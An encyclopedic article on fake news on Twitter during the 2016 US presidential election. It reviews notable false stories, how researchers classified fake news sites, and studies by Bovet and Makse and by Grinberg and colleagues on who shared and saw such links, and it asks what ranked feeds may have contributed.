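# Fake News on Twitter in the 2016 US Presidential Election and the Role of Recommendation Algorithms

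## Twitter, fake news and the 2016 election

Invented news stories circulated widely on social media during the campaign for the US presidential election of 8 November 2016, in which the Republican Donald Trump defeated the Democrat Hillary Clinton. Some came from websites that copied the look of local newspapers or television stations. Others began as posts by private users, or by accounts that a Russian organisation ran under American names. Within days of the result, journalists, politicians and the social media companies were arguing over whether such stories had helped to elect Trump. Although Facebook was far larger, much of the later research concerns Twitter because most tweets were public and researchers could collect them in bulk. Most Facebook posts were visible only to the user's friends and the company.

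### How Twitter worked in 2016

Twitter users wrote short posts (tweets), which could include a picture, a video or a link to another web page. Each user chose accounts to follow, often hundreds of them, and those accounts' tweets appeared in the user's home timeline, the feed shown on opening Twitter. Users could also retweet a post, which shared it with all of their own followers, who could do the same. A tweet could therefore reach people who had never heard of its author, and a link could spread widely among people who never opened it.

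For years Twitter's home timeline showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. In February 2016 the company began to offer a ranked feed, in which software orders posts by predicted interest. Twitter explained in *Never miss important Tweets from people you follow* that users who switched the feature on would find the tweets "you're most likely to care about" at the top after some time away, with the rest below, still newest first.

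In the spring of 2016, 21% of American adults used Twitter and 68% used Facebook, according to Pew Research Center's *Social Media Update 2016* (2016). Pew also found that 36% of internet users under 30 used Twitter, compared with 24% of all internet users. Twitter's *Q1'17 Shareholder Letter* (2017) reported 67 million monthly users in the United States at the end of 2016. That is more than 21% of the adult population, but the company was counting accounts, and teenagers have accounts and some people have several. In an early 2016 survey for Pew Research Center's *News Use Across Social Media Platforms 2016* (2016), 59% of Twitter users got news on Twitter and 66% of Facebook users got news on Facebook.

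### Three false stories

The most famous false story of the campaign was that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump. It first appeared on WTOE 5 News, a site named like a local television station. FactCheck.org noted in *Did the Pope Endorse Trump?* that the site's "about" page described it as a "fantasy news website". Snopes dates the story to July 2016. Sanders (2025), writing for PolitiFact, gives 21 October, but that is when FactCheck.org consulted the undated page. July is more likely because the fake statement attributed to the Pope complains about the FBI's decision not to recommend prosecuting Clinton, which the bureau announced early that month.

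The story then moved to Ending the Fed, a site founded by Ovidiu Drobota, a 24-year-old Romanian, according to Romania Insider's *24-year Romanian runs one of the top pro-Trump propaganda sites* (2016). The disclaimer on WTOE's "about" page did not help readers there. By election night the story had drawn nearly a million reactions of various kinds on Facebook, according to a reference entry from Salem Press.

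Cameron Harris, a 23-year-old recent college graduate in Annapolis, Maryland, wrote a false story about election fraud to make money. He had bought the abandoned web address ChristianTimesNewspaper.com for $5. Trump had told a crowd in Columbus, Ohio, that he feared a rigged election, so Harris invented a Columbus electrical worker who had come across boxes of ballots already marked for Clinton. He illustrated the story with a British newspaper's photograph of an election in England. He published it on 30 September and promoted it through half a dozen Facebook pages he had created for the purpose. Ohio's secretary of state denied the story within days.

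Scott Shane of *The New York Times* later tracked down Harris and interviewed him for an article that the Star Tribune carried as *Creator of anti-Clinton fake news campaign...* (2017). Harris's fake story took him fifteen minutes to write and earned about $5,000 within a few days, out of the $22,000 he made from Google advertisements during the campaign. CrowdTangle, a service that tracks web audiences, estimated that users shared the story with six million people, though the number who read it must have been much smaller.

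On election day Naim Tyler, a 20-year-old Trump supporter with a following on the far right, tweeted a video of himself pressing Trump's name on a voting machine while the light stayed on beside Clinton's. The machine was working properly; Tyler had not followed the instructions for changing a vote. *How a right-wing troll and a Russian Twitter account...* (Zadrozny and Collins, 2018) traces how the video spread. An account named @TEN_GOP, which posed as the Republican Party of Tennessee, posted it as proof that a machine in Pennsylvania was refusing votes for Trump and asked its followers to retweet it. The tweet received more than 29,000 retweets. By noon the far-right site Gateway Pundit had published an article, and an Infowars article drew more than 50,000 engagements on Facebook. *The Washington Post* included the tweet in its live blog. Trump said on Fox News that day that machines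 were turning Republican votes into Democratic ones. ProPublica's correction reached a small fraction of the video's audience.

Staff of the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg ran @TEN_GOP. The US indictment of the agency, which the BBC published in full as *Russia-Trump inquiry*, lists spreading "distrust towards the candidates and the political system in general" as one of the agency's aims. Tyler said he had known nothing of this and had never meant to suggest the election was rigged.

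Fake news creators often mixed financial and political motives with mischief. Jestin Coler, a registered Democrat in a Los Angeles suburb, owned the "Denver Guardian", which looked like a city newspaper but had only one news story, a fabricated report of the murder-suicide of an FBI agent suspected of leaking Clinton's emails. In an NPR interview, which GBH published as *We tracked down a fake news creator in the suburbs* (2016), Coler said he had started out to embarrass the far right by feeding it fiction. He also agreed that $10,000 to $30,000 a month was a fair estimate of his income. In Veles, a town in Macedonia, young men ran more than a hundred political sites. The journalist Subramanian met one who left high school after his site earned $150 from Google advertisements in a month. OCCRP's *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* (2018) found that partisan American writers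 were also involved, including a Republican candidate for Nevada's State Assembly.

Harris and Coler both said they wrote against Clinton because Trump's supporters were keener on fake stories. Harris said he would have smeared Trump if it had paid. Coler said his writers had tried inventing stories for liberals, but commenters debunked them almost at once. These are the sellers' own accounts of their customers and deserve some caution, though the lists of the most popular false stories also lean heavily in Trump's favor.

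### The BuzzFeed News comparison

The best known of those lists came out the week after the election and did more than anything else to alarm the public about fake news. Craig Silverman's analysis for BuzzFeed News, *Viral fake election news outperformed real news on Facebook*, compared the 20 most successful false election stories with the 20 most successful election stories from 19 major news sites. From August to election day, the false stories collected 8,711,000 shares, reactions and comments on Facebook, about 18% more than the 7,367,000 for the real ones. The major outlets had led easily in the two earlier three-month periods. Seventeen of the 20 false stories were openly for Trump or against Clinton. Ending the Fed, a site whose web address had existed only since March, published four of the ten most successful false stories.

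To find the false stories, the BuzzFeed team searched a commercial database of Facebook engagement, meaning users' measurable reactions to a post. They used keywords such as the candidates' names, and lists of sites known for hoaxes or extreme partisanship. They acknowledged that they might have missed some popular false stories, in which case their total for false stories is too low.

The comparison's larger limits may exaggerate the reach of fake news. The forty stories were a tiny part of what Facebook users saw, as a company spokesman objected at the time, and they excluded thousands of ordinary news stories that each drew a modest response. Silverman agreed. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Elections fake news problem*, he said he was claiming only that the top 20 fake stories had beaten the top 20 mainstream ones, not that fake news had beaten mainstream news in total. Engagement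 also doesn't measure reading, since users can share a headline without opening the article, and BuzzFeed News thought it likely that the major sites had received more visits. The top fake stories overtook the mainstream ones partly because engagement with the major outlets' top stories fell. Those outlets' three biggest stories came in February, one of them with 2.2 million engagements, and their best after July had 876,000.

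The comparison also depends on which sites count as fake. *The scale of Facebook's problem depends upon how 'fake news' is classified* repeated it for the 2020 election and found that the problem had grown worse under Silverman's classification, which includes hyperpartisan sites, but that the result was different under a stricter one. BuzzFeed News's comparison covered only Facebook, not Twitter.

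### What "fake news" means

The phrase "fake news" dates back to at least 1925, when *Harper's Magazine* ran an article on "Fake news and the public". Its meaning shifted quickly after 2016. *Dead Reckoning* (Data & Society, 2018) traces it from one of Silverman's headlines that year to the Trump administration's use of it against *The New York Times*, CNN and BuzzFeed. In January 2017, an interviewer on Jefferson Public Radio remarked that the president often seemed to use it for accurate information that upset him. Trump kept using the phrase, which appeared in 366 of 5,790 of his tweets, according to a 2019 report from George Washington University. Even Harris used it when BuzzFeed published an unverified dossier on Trump and Russia, tweeting that "explosive but unverified" could describe every fake news headline ever.

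Researchers who kept the term "fake news" needed a definition they could apply to millions of tweets. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2019), Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues define fake news outlets as those that have the trappings of news production but lack the "editorial norms and processes" that make news accurate. The label applies to the publisher, so every link to its website counts as fake news, whatever the story. Later studies often use a broader label, "low-credibility source", for sites that fact-checkers or rating services judge unreliable.

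Defining fake news by its source means that any figure for "fake news on Twitter" measures links to certain websites. This is practical because a computer can match every link against a list of sites, whereas nobody can check every story. But it misclassifies some true stories and misses some falsehoods. Infowars is on the list that Grinberg and colleagues used, so an accurate report there would count as fake news, while an error in an ordinary newspaper would not. Their analysis also covers only tweets that link to a page outside Twitter, so it would miss Tyler's video, with its 29,000 retweets, but include a tweet linking to the Infowars article about it.

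### Two meanings of amplification

The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told BuzzFeed News in 2016, "Facebook should be fighting misinformation, not amplifying it." The word "amplify" has caused a lot of confusion because people use it to mean two different things.

One way false news spreads on Twitter is resharing. On 9 November 2016, a man in Austin, Texas, tweeted photographs of parked coaches and said they had brought in protesters against Trump. He was mistaken. Texas Public Radio (2016) reported that the coaches were there for a software conference and that he had only about 40 followers. Two days later the tweet had more than 15,000 retweets, according to Boston 25 News, and the talk-show host Rush Limbaugh had picked it up. An account that retweets may be run by a person, a paid impostor or a social bot, which is software that posts as if it were a person.

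The platform's software can also affect what users see. Algorithmic amplification is the extra reach that a post gets in a ranked feed compared with a chronological one. Suppose a user follows 500 accounts and reads 50 tweets at a sitting. Every tweet those accounts send or retweet is a potential exposure, meaning that the user might see it. In a chronological feed, which 50 the user sees depends on the time of day. In a ranked feed, it also depends on the software's predictions. If false stories provoke more reactions than true ones, software that predicts reactions may place them higher, even if nobody intended it. Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University, raised this possibility about Twitter when Stein (2019), in *How conservative 'supersharers' drove fake news in the 2016 election*, asked him about the study by Grinberg and colleagues. That study treats every tweet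 in a feed as equally likely to be seen.

The two kinds of amplification are hard to separate afterwards. More people see and retweet a tweet that ranks higher, and their retweets put it into more timelines, where the software can rank it again. The Austin tweet was retweeted 15,000 times, but that count cannot show how many of the accounts came across it because of ranking. The difference matters for any remedy, because removing bots would do little about a fault in the ranking, and returning to the chronological feed would leave the bots in place.

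Three questions remain about Twitter in 2016: how far false news spread and among whom, what the ranking algorithm contributed, and whether exposure changed people's beliefs or behavior, especially their votes. Researchers can answer most of the first by counting tweets and followers. The second requires comparing users with a ranked feed to similar users without one. No known study did this for false news in 2016, so the evidence comes from experiments and audits of later years. The third requires knowing what the same people thought before and after they saw the stories.

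## How much false news was tweeted, and from which sites

Most researchers who measured fake news on Twitter in 2016 counted links to a list of suspect websites. In one very large count, 10% of the news links in tweets about Trump and Clinton went to fake news sites, and another 15% went to extremely biased ones. Both percentages depend on which sites the list included.

### Why researchers label sites

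There are reasons besides convenience to judge publishers instead of stories. In a 2018 article in *Science*, sixteen scholars, including Nyhan and Menczer, argued that the defining element of fake news is "the intent and processes of the publisher". Budak (2019) quotes and follows this advice in *What happened?*. Another argument is that a reader who clicks through to an accurate article on a mostly false site will see the site's other headlines.

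When news is classified by site, accurate reports on fake news sites count as fake, while mainstream outlets' mistakes do not. A link to *The Washington Post*'s election-day live blog, for example, would count as traditional news even though the blog included a tweet from @TEN_GOP. Facebook has had the same difficulty. In early 2018 it announced that it would favor trustworthy publishers, and a few months later it was labeling individual articles.

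### The OpenSources list

Many researchers took their labels from OpenSources, which Melissa Zimdars, an assistant professor of communication at Merrimack College, began as a teaching aid. She put it online as a Google Doc, and Quartz's *Here’s a handy cheat sheet of false and misleading “news” sites* recommended it to readers after the election. That early version also listed The Onion, a humor site. Zimdars and several librarians later expanded the list to 1,001 entries.

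Zimdars (2016), in *False, Misleading, Clickbait-y, and/or Satirical “News” Sources*, describes six steps for judging a site:

1. Look at the web address, since one like abcnews.com.co imitates a real broadcaster.
2. Read the "about" page and look up what fact-checkers have written about the site.
3. Check whether the sources it cites exist and support the story.
4. Look at the writing style, including capital letters in headlines and whether the site follows a style guide.
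5. Look at the design.
6. Compare its Facebook posts with the articles they link to.

The reviewer then gives the site up to three tags. "Fake" is for sites that "entirely fabricate information, disseminate deceptive content, or grossly distort actual news reports". "Conspiracy" is for well-known promoters of conspiracy theories, and "bias" is for sites that may rely on propaganda and opinions presented as facts. Other tags include satire, clickbait, rumor, hate and junk science.

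Much of this depends on judgment, as Zimdars acknowledged. One reviewer wrote of a site tagged "fake", "I can't find disclaimers, but I think it's satirical". Many other "fake" tags have no explanation except a link to PolitiFact's guide to fake news sites, so agreement between two lists may only mean that one copied the other. Under the last three steps, a small site with an amateur designer and no style guide will also do worse than a rich one that publishes the same news.

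Zimdars stopped updating the list because many of the sites had closed or moved. The journalism institute Poynter had used it for an index of unreliable sites. Hearing Voices thanks her by name in *Unreliable News Sites*, a draft of that index. Poynter withdrew the index in May 2019, citing "weaknesses in the methodology", according to the Social Science Research Council's *Update*.

### What 2.3 million people linked to

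Bovet and Makse (2018), in *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*, used Twitter's search service to collect 171 million English-language tweets that named either candidate, posted by 11 million users between 1 June and 8 November 2016. About 55 million linked to a page outside Twitter. Bovet and Makse followed shortened links to their destinations and matched each site against OpenSources. They sorted ordinary news outlets from left to right using two services that rate media bias, and dropped any site with less than 1% of its category's tweets. That left 117 sites, with 30.7 million tweets from 2.3 million users.

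| Category (most-tweeted site) | Tweets (millions) | Share of tweets | Tweets per user | Share sent through unofficial apps | Tweets per user of unofficial apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news (Gateway Pundit) | 3.0 | 10% | 14.6 | 19% | 80 |
| Extreme bias, right (Breitbart) | 4.0 | 13% | 13.5 | 9% | 37 |
| Right (Fox News) | 4.0 | 13% | 9.7 | 11% | 25 |
| Right-leaning (*Wall Street Journal*) | 1.0 | 3% | 3.7 | 18% | 11 |
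| Center (CNN) | 6.3 | 21% | 6.1 | 20% | 27 |
| Left-leaning (*New York Times*) | 7.5 | 24% | 5.9 | 14% | 19 |
| Left (Huffington Post) | 4.4 | 14% | 6.5 | 14% | 17 |
| Extreme bias, left (Daily News Bin) | 0.6 | 2% | 6.1 | 6% | 11 |

Breitbart drew 1.85 million tweets, second only to CNN and slightly ahead of *The New York Times*. Gateway Pundit, which had helped to spread Tyler's video, drew 762,000, more than NBC News.

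People who linked to fake news sites did so about 15 times each over the five months, more than twice the rate for center or left-leaning news. Fake and extremely biased sites therefore received 25% of the tweets, although Bovet and Makse put their share of users at only 12%. Someone who linked to both CNN and Infowars counts once in each category, so the 12% is a share of a total that includes many people more than once. In all, 204,899 users linked to a fake news site at least once, about 9% of the 2.3 million.

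An unofficial app is any program for posting tweets that Twitter didn't make. Some are bots, but many are scheduling tools for newsrooms; CNN posted mainly through one called Sprinklr. This explains why center news has as high a share of tweets from unofficial apps as fake news does. Only 3% of the users who linked to fake news did so through an unofficial app, but they averaged 80 tweets each, more than double the average for any other category. Bovet and Makse took this as a sign of bots. The evidence is indirect, because an enthusiast with a scheduling tool would produce the same pattern, and other researchers have used more specific tests.

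### Where to draw the line

The 25% combines fake news with extremely biased news from the right and the left. Breitbart accounts for almost a quarter of those tweets. Zimdars tagged it as political, unreliable and biased, but not as fake or conspiratorial. If Breitbart counts as an ordinary right-wing outlet, the share falls from 25% to about 19%. Bovet and Makse wrote that treating Breitbart separately did not change their results significantly, but they were referring to patterns of activity and retweeting, not to this total.

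The 10% for fake news is less solid than it looks, too. Bovet and Makse counted a site as fake news if OpenSources had tagged it either "fake" or "conspiracy". Only seven of their 16 fake news sites have the "fake" tag in Zimdars's document. Those seven account for about 400,000 tweets, which is 13% of the category and little more than 1% of all the news links. Gateway Pundit, Truthfeed and Infowars, which together make up 60% of the category, are there because of the "conspiracy" tag. (Zimdars may have changed some tags after Bovet and Makse used the list.)

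Ending the Fed, which did so well on BuzzFeed News's list of false stories, has only the "bias" tag, so its 88,000 tweets are not part of the 10%. WTOE 5 News, the Denver Guardian and Harris's Christian Times Newspaper all have the "fake" tag but are missing from the 16, presumably because each fell below the 1% cutoff. The sites that invented the most notorious stories of 2016 therefore contribute almost nothing to the best-known measure of fake news on Twitter, which mostly reflects a few large, very partisan sites that mixed true stories with false ones.

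Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020), in *Higher Ground?*, tested how much the choice of list changes the measured share of fake news. They applied five lists of fake news sites, including Zimdars's, to about a million tweets with news links, drawn from daily random samples of tweets naming Trump or Clinton. The share of fake news ranged from under 3% to over 40%, depending on the list. Most of the difference came from sites of mixed accuracy, and without them the range was 1.3% to 20.1%. The five lists named 1,884 sites in total, of which about half appeared on only one list and 5.7% appeared on all five.

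Other results hardly depended on which list the researchers used. The share of fake news rose during the general election campaign with every list, so it makes sense to trust the trends in this research more than the levels. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* converts many ratings to a common scale from zero to one to reduce the disagreement.

The estimate also depends on which users are studied. Grinberg and colleagues studied a panel of registered voters, using their own list of fake news sites, and estimated that these sites made up about 5% of the political links those voters might have seen. The 10% share also seems to have fallen by the next election. *Shifting Polarization and Twitter News Influencers between two U.S. Presidential Elections* (2021) compared tweets naming the candidates in 2016 and 2020. The share linking to fake news sites fell from 10% to 6%, and the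 share linking to extremely biased right-wing sites fell from 13% to 6%, but the proportion of users who posted fake news links did not fall.

### Who retweeted whom

Bovet and Makse also mapped how links passed between users, with a separate network for each category of news. Each user is a node. If Ann tweets a link to Infowars and Bob retweets it, an edge, or arrow, runs from Ann to Bob, the direction the information moved. Even if Bob retweets Ann ten times, there is only one arrow, so the number of arrows leaving Ann is the number of different people who retweeted her, and the number arriving at Bob is the number of different people he retweeted.

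The fake news network had about 176,000 users and 1.14 million retweet links, or 6.5 links per user. The center news network had five times as many users, 865,000, but only 2.9 links per user. The fake news network was denser because its members retweeted one another a lot, whereas much of the center network consisted of people who retweeted one or two famous accounts. Almost 230,000 different users retweeted CNN, compared with about 42,000 for the most widely retweeted account in the fake news network.

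Fake news may have spread without a major outlet like CNN because a committed group of users kept sharing it. Bovet and Makse suggest instead that the network of users sharing center news might contain equally close-knit groups of enthusiasts, but that a huge number of casual users hides them in the average.

@PatrioticFolks, also known as "Annabelle Trump", retweeted 1,232 people in the fake news network, more than any other user did. Her profile picture came from the catalog of a website selling western clothes. Most of her tweets linked to a single fake news site, and most came from Twitter's ordinary web page, which suggests that a person was typing them. Far fewer people retweeted her, so she was not a leading source of fake news for other users.

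To find the leading suppliers, Bovet and Makse used a measure called collective influence, which is higher for accounts that reach people who are themselves widely retweeted. They took the number of users who retweeted an account, minus one, and multiplied it by the sum of the same quantity for every account two retweet steps further on. They then removed the account with the highest score, recalculated, and repeated this until the network split into small, disconnected groups, ranking accounts by the order in which they were removed.

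Twitter gave a blue check mark to public figures and organizations whose identity it had confirmed. The mark appeared on 24 of the top 25 spreaders of center news, all 25 of the top spreaders of left-leaning news, and only seven of the top 25 spreaders of fake news. Of the other 18 fake news spreaders, 16 were unverified and two had since disappeared. The top two were @PrisonPlanet and @RealAlexJones, both connected with Infowars. Trump was fifth and his eldest son fourteenth. Because the labels apply to sites, these rankings show that widely retweeted tweets from both men linked to sites on the list, but not that either man tweeted a false story.

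Some accounts further down, such as @Italians4Trump, looked like those of private citizens, and Bovet and Makse could not tell whether they belonged to real people, bots or impostors. The researchers found that Twitter or the owners had deleted 28 leading accounts across all the categories, mostly ones that spread fake and extremely biased news. The deleted accounts had a median of 2,224 tweets, compared with two for all users in the data. At least 24 of them were still tweeting after election day.

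### Leaders and followers

Bovet and Makse wanted to know whether these leading spreaders drove the conversation or followed it. They trained a program on hashtags, which classified 64% of users as Clinton supporters and 28% as Trump supporters, although Trump's supporters tweeted 1.5 times as much. They then counted tweets in every 15-minute interval for ten groups: each candidate's supporters, and the top 100 spreaders in each of the eight categories. They subtracted the long-term trend and the daily rhythm to isolate unusual bursts and lulls.

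The researchers tested for a form of Granger causality. Group A "causes" activity in group B if A's recent bursts help to predict B's, after allowing for the recent activity of B itself and of the other groups. The test looked back up to four and a half hours. Each effect is the number of standard deviations B's activity would change after a one-standard-deviation increase in A's.

The leading spreaders of center and left-leaning news, mostly journalists and news outlets, had the strongest effects on Clinton supporters, at about 0.065 and 0.062. Trump supporters' activity affected the leading fake news spreaders (0.10) much more than those spreaders affected Trump supporters (0.009). Bovet and Makse concluded that journalists led the conversation among Clinton supporters, while fake news spreaders followed the mood of Trump supporters.

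The fake news half of that conclusion is much stronger. Clinton supporters also affected the center and left-leaning spreaders, at about 0.04, so influence ran both ways, with the journalists having slightly more. All of these effects are small compared with the effect of Clinton supporters' past activity on their later activity, which was 0.65.

This kind of analysis can show which group's bursts tend to come first, but it cannot rule out a common cause outside Twitter. If journalists tweet about a televised event immediately and other viewers take half an hour, the journalists will appear to have caused the viewers' tweets. Bovet and Makse acknowledge this but argue that the outside cause was probably the journalists' own newsrooms. That is reasonable for a scoop, but not for a presidential debate, which journalists and other viewers watch at the same time.

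The method also misses slow effects. If fake news gradually made Trump supporters angrier over the summer, removing the trend from the data would have removed that change too. And the method doesn't separate out the effect of Twitter's software. A supporter's tweet might reach a fake news spreader because the spreader follows that person or because the ranked feed put it at the top, and the timing would look much the same.

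### Fake news rose as the election approached

Budak's study sampled 5,000 random tweets that mentioned Trump and 5,000 that mentioned Clinton for each day from May 2014 to the end of 2016, so a few very busy days could not dominate the results. Her list of fake news sites combined five earlier lists. She found that individual articles from fake and traditional outlets were about equally popular, averaging 2.88 and 2.8 sharers in her sample. But traditional outlets produced far more articles, and about four people shared traditional news for every one who shared fake news.

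The share of fake news was around 20% before the party conventions in July, about 30% after them, and close to 40% just before the election. It was higher in tweets about Clinton than in tweets about Trump. These shares are well above Bovet and Makse's 10%, probably largely because the list of sites is longer.

Budak compared the daily share with Clinton's lead over Trump in favorability, which she calculated from Gallup's interviews with 500 adults a day. The correlation was 0.8. It was highest, at 0.85, when she matched each day's fake news with Clinton's lead four days earlier, so fake news tended to increase after Clinton's standing improved. Publishers might have attacked Clinton harder when she was ahead, her opponents might have shared more fake news then, or something else might have driven both trends.

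Budak warns that these findings don't show that fake news affected the election, and that it seems to have reacted to the campaign more than it shaped it. The four-day delay is also uncertain. She plotted both series as 15-day averages, and if she compared those averages rather than the daily figures, the smoothing could account for some of the correlation and blur the timing.

Budak also sorted the articles by topic. Clinton's emails accounted for 31% of the fake news shares and 16% of the traditional ones, while the state of the race accounted for 24% and 48%. Gallup had asked people what they had recently read, seen or heard about each candidate, and Budak scored the words in their answers by whether they were more typical of fake or traditional articles. What people remembered about Clinton was closer to the fake news coverage, especially among Republicans, and "email" was one of the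 words that pushed the score in that direction. But traditional outlets also gave the emails more attention than the economy, so people who mentioned them to Gallup could easily have heard about them from an outlet like CNN.

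## The few accounts that shared and saw most of it

Counts of links show how much fake news people posted during the campaign, but not how many voters had it in their feeds. To estimate this, Grinberg and colleagues studied 16,442 voters on Twitter. Sixteen of them posted four fifths of the group's links to fake news sites, and most of the others had little fake news in their feeds.

### From voter records to Twitter accounts

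Grinberg and colleagues began with almost two million voter records from TargetSmart, a company that compiles them. They chose voters whose combination of first and last name was unique in their state, which is true of about half of all voters. They then searched for these names among 290 million Twitter profiles. If a name returned one to ten profiles, they checked the location on each and accepted a match only if every profile gave a usable location and exactly one fit the voter.

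Suppose the only Zelda Quimby registered in Ohio shares her name with two Twitter users, one in Cleveland and one who gives no location. The second could also be in Ohio, so the researchers would drop the voter. Under this strict rule, they matched only about 1% of the voters. After further checks, the panel consisted of 16,442 people who tweeted at least once between 1 August and 6 December 2016.

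The researchers also ran the accounts through software that scores how bot-like each account is. It flagged 141, and they restored 15 after confirming that a person ran them. They also removed two very active accounts that seemed to have been hijacked. To test the matches between accounts and voter records, they asked annotators to judge people's gender, race and age from 131 profile photographs. Their guesses agreed with the records on gender 97% of the time and were within ten years of the recorded age 78% of the time.

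The panel resembled the registered voters in a Pew survey of Twitter users, though that group had only 133 people. The method missed anyone who used a false name or gave no location, so accounts like @TEN_GOP were not in the panel. But if a panel member followed @TEN_GOP, its tweets still counted as part of that person's feed.

### Black, red and orange sites

The researchers sorted fake news sites into black, red and orange classes. Black sites came from existing lists, compiled by journalists, fact-checkers and academics, of sites that published almost nothing but invented stories. For the other two classes, the researchers collected sites that the fact-checkers at Snopes had caught making false political claims, and kept those that had reached at least 1% of the panel's Democrats, Republicans or other voters. Annotators then looked at each site's bylines, corrections, ownership and record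 of falsehoods. They labeled a site red if its falsehoods clearly reflected a flawed editorial process, and orange if they were less sure.

Two annotators working separately agreed on whether a site was fake for 83% of sites. They agreed on 60% when choosing among all six labels, which included satire and low-quality journalism. The panel's data included 171 black, 64 red and 65 orange sites.

The black sites, which best fit the popular idea of fake news, accounted for only 0.7% of the political links in the panel's feeds. Red sites accounted for 2.4% and orange sites for 1.9%. Seven red and orange sites made up more than half of the fake news total: the Daily Caller, Gateway Pundit, Truthfeed, Infowars, The Real Strategy, Zero Hedge and Conservative Tribune. A few large partisan sites also dominated Bovet and Makse's count.

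### Estimating what was in a feed

Twitter does not publish what each user sees, so Grinberg and colleagues estimated potential exposures. They listed the accounts each panel member followed, counted those accounts' tweets in a random 10% sample of all tweets, and multiplied by ten. If the sample contained 12 tweets with Infowars links from accounts that one panel member followed, they estimated that 120 such tweets had reached that person's feed. A tweet from an account that five panel members followed counted as five potential exposures.

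To pick out the political tweets among those with links, the researchers used 111 keywords and a program that learned each day's political vocabulary. In a test on 20,000 hand-labeled tweets, 83% of the tweets the program called political were political, and it caught more than 95% of the election tweets. This left 89,875 political links that panel members had posted and more than 640 million potential exposures.

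The multiplication gives a good estimate for the whole panel but a poor one for any one person. Someone with three fake news links in their feed would most likely be recorded as having none, and otherwise as having ten or more. The researchers also collected the lists of followed accounts in December 2016, so an account that someone followed only after the election is counted as if it had been in their feed since August.

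### Sixteen supersharers

Fake news sources accounted for 5.0% of the panel's potential exposures to political links and 6.7% of the political links its members posted. Both figures rose in the last weeks of the campaign. On the worst days, fake news made up more than 8% of exposures and more than 18% of shares.

Sixteen people, whom the researchers call supersharers, made up 0.1% of the panel and posted 79.8% of its links to fake news sources. The median supersharer tweeted 71 times a day, compared with 0.1 times for the median panel member. Supersharers posted a median of 7.6 political links a day, of which 1.7 led to fake news sources. Together they posted a quarter of all the panel's political links. Another 24 heavy posters shared almost as many political links but less than 4% of the links to fake news sources, so posting a lot about politics did not by itself make someone a supersharer.

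Supersharers lived all over the country and were disproportionately Republican, female and aged 50 or over. Only four of the sixteen were men. The researchers thought many were probably cyborgs, accounts that a person runs with some automation. Their tweets often repeated an article's headline word for word, and 29% of them, excluding retweets, credited a source with "via" and an account name, compared with 12% for the rest of the panel. This is weak evidence of automation, because a news site's share button can fill in the same text when a person clicks it.

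To check whether this concentration was unusual, the researchers compared fake news with 10,000 random sets of other websites. They used the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone has an equal amount and approaches one if a few people have nearly everything. Exposure to fake news had a coefficient of 0.96, compared with about 0.73 for a typical random set. Sharing was also more concentrated for fake news than for more than 99% of the random sets.

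A sample of sixteen is too small to draw many conclusions about what supersharers are like. One wrong match would change the percentage of women by six points, and such errors were possible, as shown by the two hijacked accounts the researchers removed.

### Why exposure is less concentrated than it looks

Exposure was also concentrated, with 1% of the panel accounting for 80.0% of the potential exposures to fake news sources. The researchers call these people superconsumers, but they cannot have read everything in their feeds, because the median superconsumer's feed had nearly 4,700 political links a day, compared with 49 for the median panel member. Superconsumers stood out for the number of accounts they followed.

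The sixteen supersharers had 31.8% of the panel's exposures to fake news. Their feeds contained a median of about 1,000 fake news links and almost 9,000 other political links a day, or one every nine seconds around the clock, which is more than anyone could read. Someone who follows thousands of accounts probably sees a smaller fraction of their feed than someone who follows a hundred, so the fake news that people actually saw was probably less concentrated than the 80% exposure figure suggests. The finding about sharing does not have this problem, because it is based on links that a person, or an app working for them, actually posted.

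### About ten links in the last month

Grinberg and colleagues excluded the heaviest posters and superconsumers from the rest of the analysis. The other 99% of the panel averaged 204 potential exposures to fake news sources in the last month of the campaign. If people saw 5% of what was in their feeds, they saw about ten of these links on average. Surveys and web browsing records had produced similar averages.

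Exposure varied widely around the average, which includes 3,489 members who had almost no politics in their feeds. Without them, the average would be about 259 potential exposures, or 13 seen. But the median person outside the heaviest groups had only ten potential exposures over the four months, an estimate based on a single fake news link in the 10% sample. If people saw 5% of their potential exposures, that person would probably have seen none.

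The 5% comes from *Measuring Click and Share Dynamics on Social Media* (Wang, Ramachandran and Chaintreau, 2016), which presents a way to estimate clicks on Twitter links from public data. They studied a news publisher with a large readership, whose followers may treat its tweets differently from how a Trump supporter treats a friend's retweet of Infowars. Grinberg and colleagues inferred from this work that people see 5% "or more" of their potential exposures, and warned that the fraction probably varies a lot between people. If the true figure were 2%, the average would be four links in the month, and if it were 20%, about forty.

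Seeing a link also doesn't mean opening it. *Social Clicks* covers a month of links to five leading news sites, which drew 9.6 million clicks from 75 billion potential views, or one click for every 7,800.

A second weakness, which matters more for the role of Twitter's software, is that potential exposure ignores a tweet's place in the feed. By August 2016, Twitter was ranking some of what users saw. If the ranking put fake news near the top, people might have seen 15% of those links and 5% of the rest, for an average of about 30 fake news links instead of ten. If it put them lower, the average would be below ten. The study would report 204 potential exposures in every case, so it cannot show whether the algorithm increased or reduced exposure to fake news. The study also leaves out tweets that Twitter recommended from accounts the person did not follow.

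### Politics and age

Grinberg and colleagues estimated each person's politics from how closely their feed resembled those of registered Democrats or Republicans and from how their neighborhood had voted in 2012. They used these estimates to divide the panel into five groups, leaving out people with little politics in their feeds.

| Group | People | Average potential exposures to fake news, last month | Seen, at 5% | Average share of political links in feed | Shared any fake news, among those who shared political links |
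|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme left | 1,386 | 121 | 6 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Left | 6,011 | 172 | 9 | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Center | 2,195 | 246 | 12 | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Right | 2,609 | 476 | 24 | 2.5% | 11.6% |
| Extreme right | 570 | 576 | 29 | 3.3% | 21.3% |

People on the extreme right had nearly five times as many potential exposures to fake news as people on the extreme left, even though their feeds contained fewer political links overall. Still, fake news made up on average only about one in thirty of those links, and most people on the extreme right who shared political links never shared one from a fake news source.

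Age and interest in politics were the strongest predictors of how much of a person's political feed was fake news. Among people with similar politics, a 70-year-old had roughly one and a half to two times the share of a 30-year-old. People with ten times as many political links in their feeds had about double the proportion of fake news, and so about twenty times as many fake news links. The researchers suggested several reasons for the effect of age, including weaker digital skills, cognitive decline and differences between generations, but could not tell from their data which was right.

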